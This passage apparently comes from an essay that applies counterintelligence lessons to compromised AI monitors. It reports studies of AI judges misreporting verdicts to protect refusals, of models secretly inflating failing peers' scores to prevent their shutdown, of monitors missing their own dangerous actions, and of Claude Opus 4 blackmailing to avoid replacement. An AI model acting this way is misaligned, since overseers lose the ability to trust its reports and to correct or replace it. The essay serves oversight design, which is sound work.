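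Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. With these descriptions, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. That is a big improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, so a search that finds nothing is only slightly reassuring. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and this kind of search would find it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After an unsuccessful search, the chance is still:

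0.1 × 0.85 / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 8.6%

Anthropic warns that the descriptions also sometimes invent details, so its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards a description for identifying an activation, which it can do without explaining the activation correctly. Similarly, "the tall Russian by the door" may pick out the right man even if he is Polish.

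*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one publicly released version. A true account of an activation beat accounts of unrelated activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat an account that differed by a single false claim in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, and 35 is too few to be confident that it did better than guessing. The false claims were about the conversation itself, which anyone can check, so claims about a model's plans may be even harder to judge.

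Further training doesn't simply fix this. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that more training made descriptions more useful for predicting behavior but also added unsupported details, though a modified method added them more slowly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by having another model check them during a short final stage of training. They also found that long training made the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

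A more basic problem is that these descriptions may not help investigators predict what a monitor would do in a new situation. Bazzani and Mossing cite evidence that they are no better than the written transcript for predicting how a model's behavior would change if its instructions changed. A hidden loyalty might therefore not show up in the activations until the signal that triggers it appears. The method also takes too much computation to use on every word of a long session. Finally, the model that writes the descriptions starts out as a copy of the suspect model, so if the suspect is compromised, the copy might misdescribe its activations, though nobody has shown that this happens.

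Even so, no polygraph examiner ever had evidence this direct. A suspicious description is a good reason to investigate a model further, but a harmless one shouldn't clear it.

### Motives

Security officers look for debts, grievances and divided loyalties. A model has no bank account, so it leaves nothing like the cash deposits that exposed Aldrich Ames. Graves writes that models do not betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego. But they may do so for ideology, or at least for something that has the same effect.

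Lynch and colleagues showed AI judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with political surveillance. They asked the judges whether the model had followed the instruction, so the correct answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 27.8% of the time when the prompt didn't mention any consequence. The rate rose to 85.6% when the prompt said that the correct answer would be used to train future models not to refuse, and fell to 16.7% when it said that the wrong answer would discourage refusals.

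Judges from other companies were wrong in only 1% to 14% of cases under the first condition. But the researchers had picked transcripts involving values that Claude models tend to defend, so other judges might fail on other subjects. A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model then usually refused to give either answer. A developer can therefore reduce but not eliminate the problem by not telling a reviewer how its verdicts will be used, which is the need-to-know rule again, and by giving it an easy way to decline.

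Models may also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which models, without being told to, raised the scores of failing models to save them from shutdown. The study behind it, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found some protective misbehavior in every model it tested. A partial replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, suggests a general reluctance to judge harshly rather than solidarity between machines. In one of the original settings, four models were no more lenient toward another AI than toward a human employee who would lose their job. Human supervisors often feel the same reluctance, as Tirole's foremen did.

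*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors missed dangerous actions more often when the action appeared as the monitor's own work earlier in the same conversation. Telling a monitor that the same model had taken the action did not have this effect. The developer should therefore show each action to the monitor in a new conversation, which is much easier than finding a human reviewer with no attachment to the person under review.

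### Deterrence

Ames and Hanssen both said that a greater risk of getting caught might have stopped them. It is unclear what punishment would mean for a model, and threatening to replace it could backfire. In the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs when it faced replacement by a model with the same goals. It never did so when there was no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals. A developer who warns a monitor that it will be retired if it misses anything may give it a reason to hide its mistakes.

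Those were older models in a contrived situation, and newer ones may react differently. Still, a developer gains little by making the threat and shouldn't tell a monitor about plans to suspend it. Deterrence remains useful against people who could tamper with a model, because they could lose their careers and freedom.

### Suspending and replacing a model

The CIA suspended Brian Kelley, an innocent man, for 21 months. Wrongly suspending an AI monitor doesn't ruin anyone's career, and the developer can later restore an exact copy. This should make developers more willing than intelligence services to act on a weak suspicion.

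But suspending a model can stop everything that depends on it. In the earlier example, a suspension cost $20,000 and a compromised monitor could do $10 million of damage, so suspension was justified above a suspicion of 0.2%. If every team uses the same monitor and there is no substitute, stopping the work might cost $5 million. The threshold then becomes:

5 / (5 + 10) ≈ 33%

Without a substitute, the developer would have to keep using a monitor it thought had a 30% chance of being compromised. A tested substitute from another source would let the developer be much more cautious.

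Philosophers disagree about whether AI models could have interests that matter morally. Kelly's remark about constitutional rights settles only the legal question. If models do have such interests, pausing one and saving a copy would probably harm it little, while deleting it or putting it through thousands of distressing tests might harm it more. Investigators need the saved copy anyway, so keeping it makes sense whichever side is right.

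### Speed

The Ames damage assessment took about a year and a half, and an AI monitor can leave far more to recheck. Reviewing ten million of the sessions that OpenAI's monitor covered in five months, at five minutes each, would take about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person.

Other models can do most of this rechecking, but they may share the original monitor's flaw. It is safer to limit how much depends on an unchecked approval, for example by delaying irreversible actions until a different reviewer has seen them. Delaying them loses some of the speed that made the AI reviewer attractive, so it makes sense only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

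An AI monitor's speed gives investigators one advantage. If a monitor behaves strangely once in 100,000 decisions and makes a million a day, it will make about ten strange decisions a day. A human officer might not make that many in a lifetime. But the developer can learn from them only if it has an independent way to notice that they were wrong.

### A mole without a director

The KGB directed its moles and tried to protect them, but a model with a flaw from training may have no one doing either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls such a model an "agentic insider threat" and argues that no test before release can detect it because it behaves correctly whenever someone tests it. That is true only because the survey defines the threat that way. Without a handler to tell the model which situations are tests, a real flaw may well show up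 in some of them.

Without an adversary directing the AI overseers, failures are easier to interpret because nobody is planting false trails. But investigators also lose what was often their best source of leads, which was people on the other side like those who exposed Felfe, Blake and Hanssen. Marked information would have the same weakness, because it reveals a leak only when an adversary acts on it.

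Sometimes someone will be directing the compromised monitor, such as a disloyal employee or a foreign service that has hijacked it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared the safety case for a fictional company's AI programmer with practice on human insiders. The safety case had overlooked the possibility that the AI might give a hostile outsider access or influence the company's own staff. Until investigators know the cause of a compromise, they should look for a person behind it as well as a flaw. If a person is involved, colleagues and informants may again be the best sources.

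### Which methods carry over

These verdicts apply to the models. The people who train and run them still need ordinary vetting, supervision and protection from false accusations.

| Method | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing losses through access lists | Carries over with changes | Investigators must identify the session, settings and tools, because every copy has the same name |
| Planting marked information | Carries over with changes | It can expose an outside director but not a flaw that serves nobody |
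| Judging a source by what it cost the adversary | Fails without a director | There may be no adversary to bear the cost |
| Judging a source by predictions made in advance | Carries over | Rerunning a model gives quicker answers than waiting years for moles to appear |
| Vetting for debts and grievances | Fails | The developer should examine the model's training and instructions instead |
| Loyalty tests | Carries over with changes | Tests are cheap and apply to every copy, but the model may recognise them |
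| Regular re-examination | Carries over | Each new version or change of settings can introduce a compromise |
| Deterrence | Fails | Threats may create a motive for misbehavior |
| Need to know | Carries over | It limits the damage whatever the cause of the compromise |
| A second reviewer | Carries over with changes | Another copy is not a second person, and models from different companies can share errors |
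| Recruiting sources inside the adversary | Fails without a director | There is nobody to recruit |
| Graded measures against suspects | Carries over with changes | A suspension wrongs no career but can stop all the copies at once |
| Outside limits on investigators | Carries over | Investigators can still become attached to a theory, and an AI investigator could be compromised |
| Damage assessment | Carries over with changes | The developer can question an exact copy, but has far more decisions to recheck |
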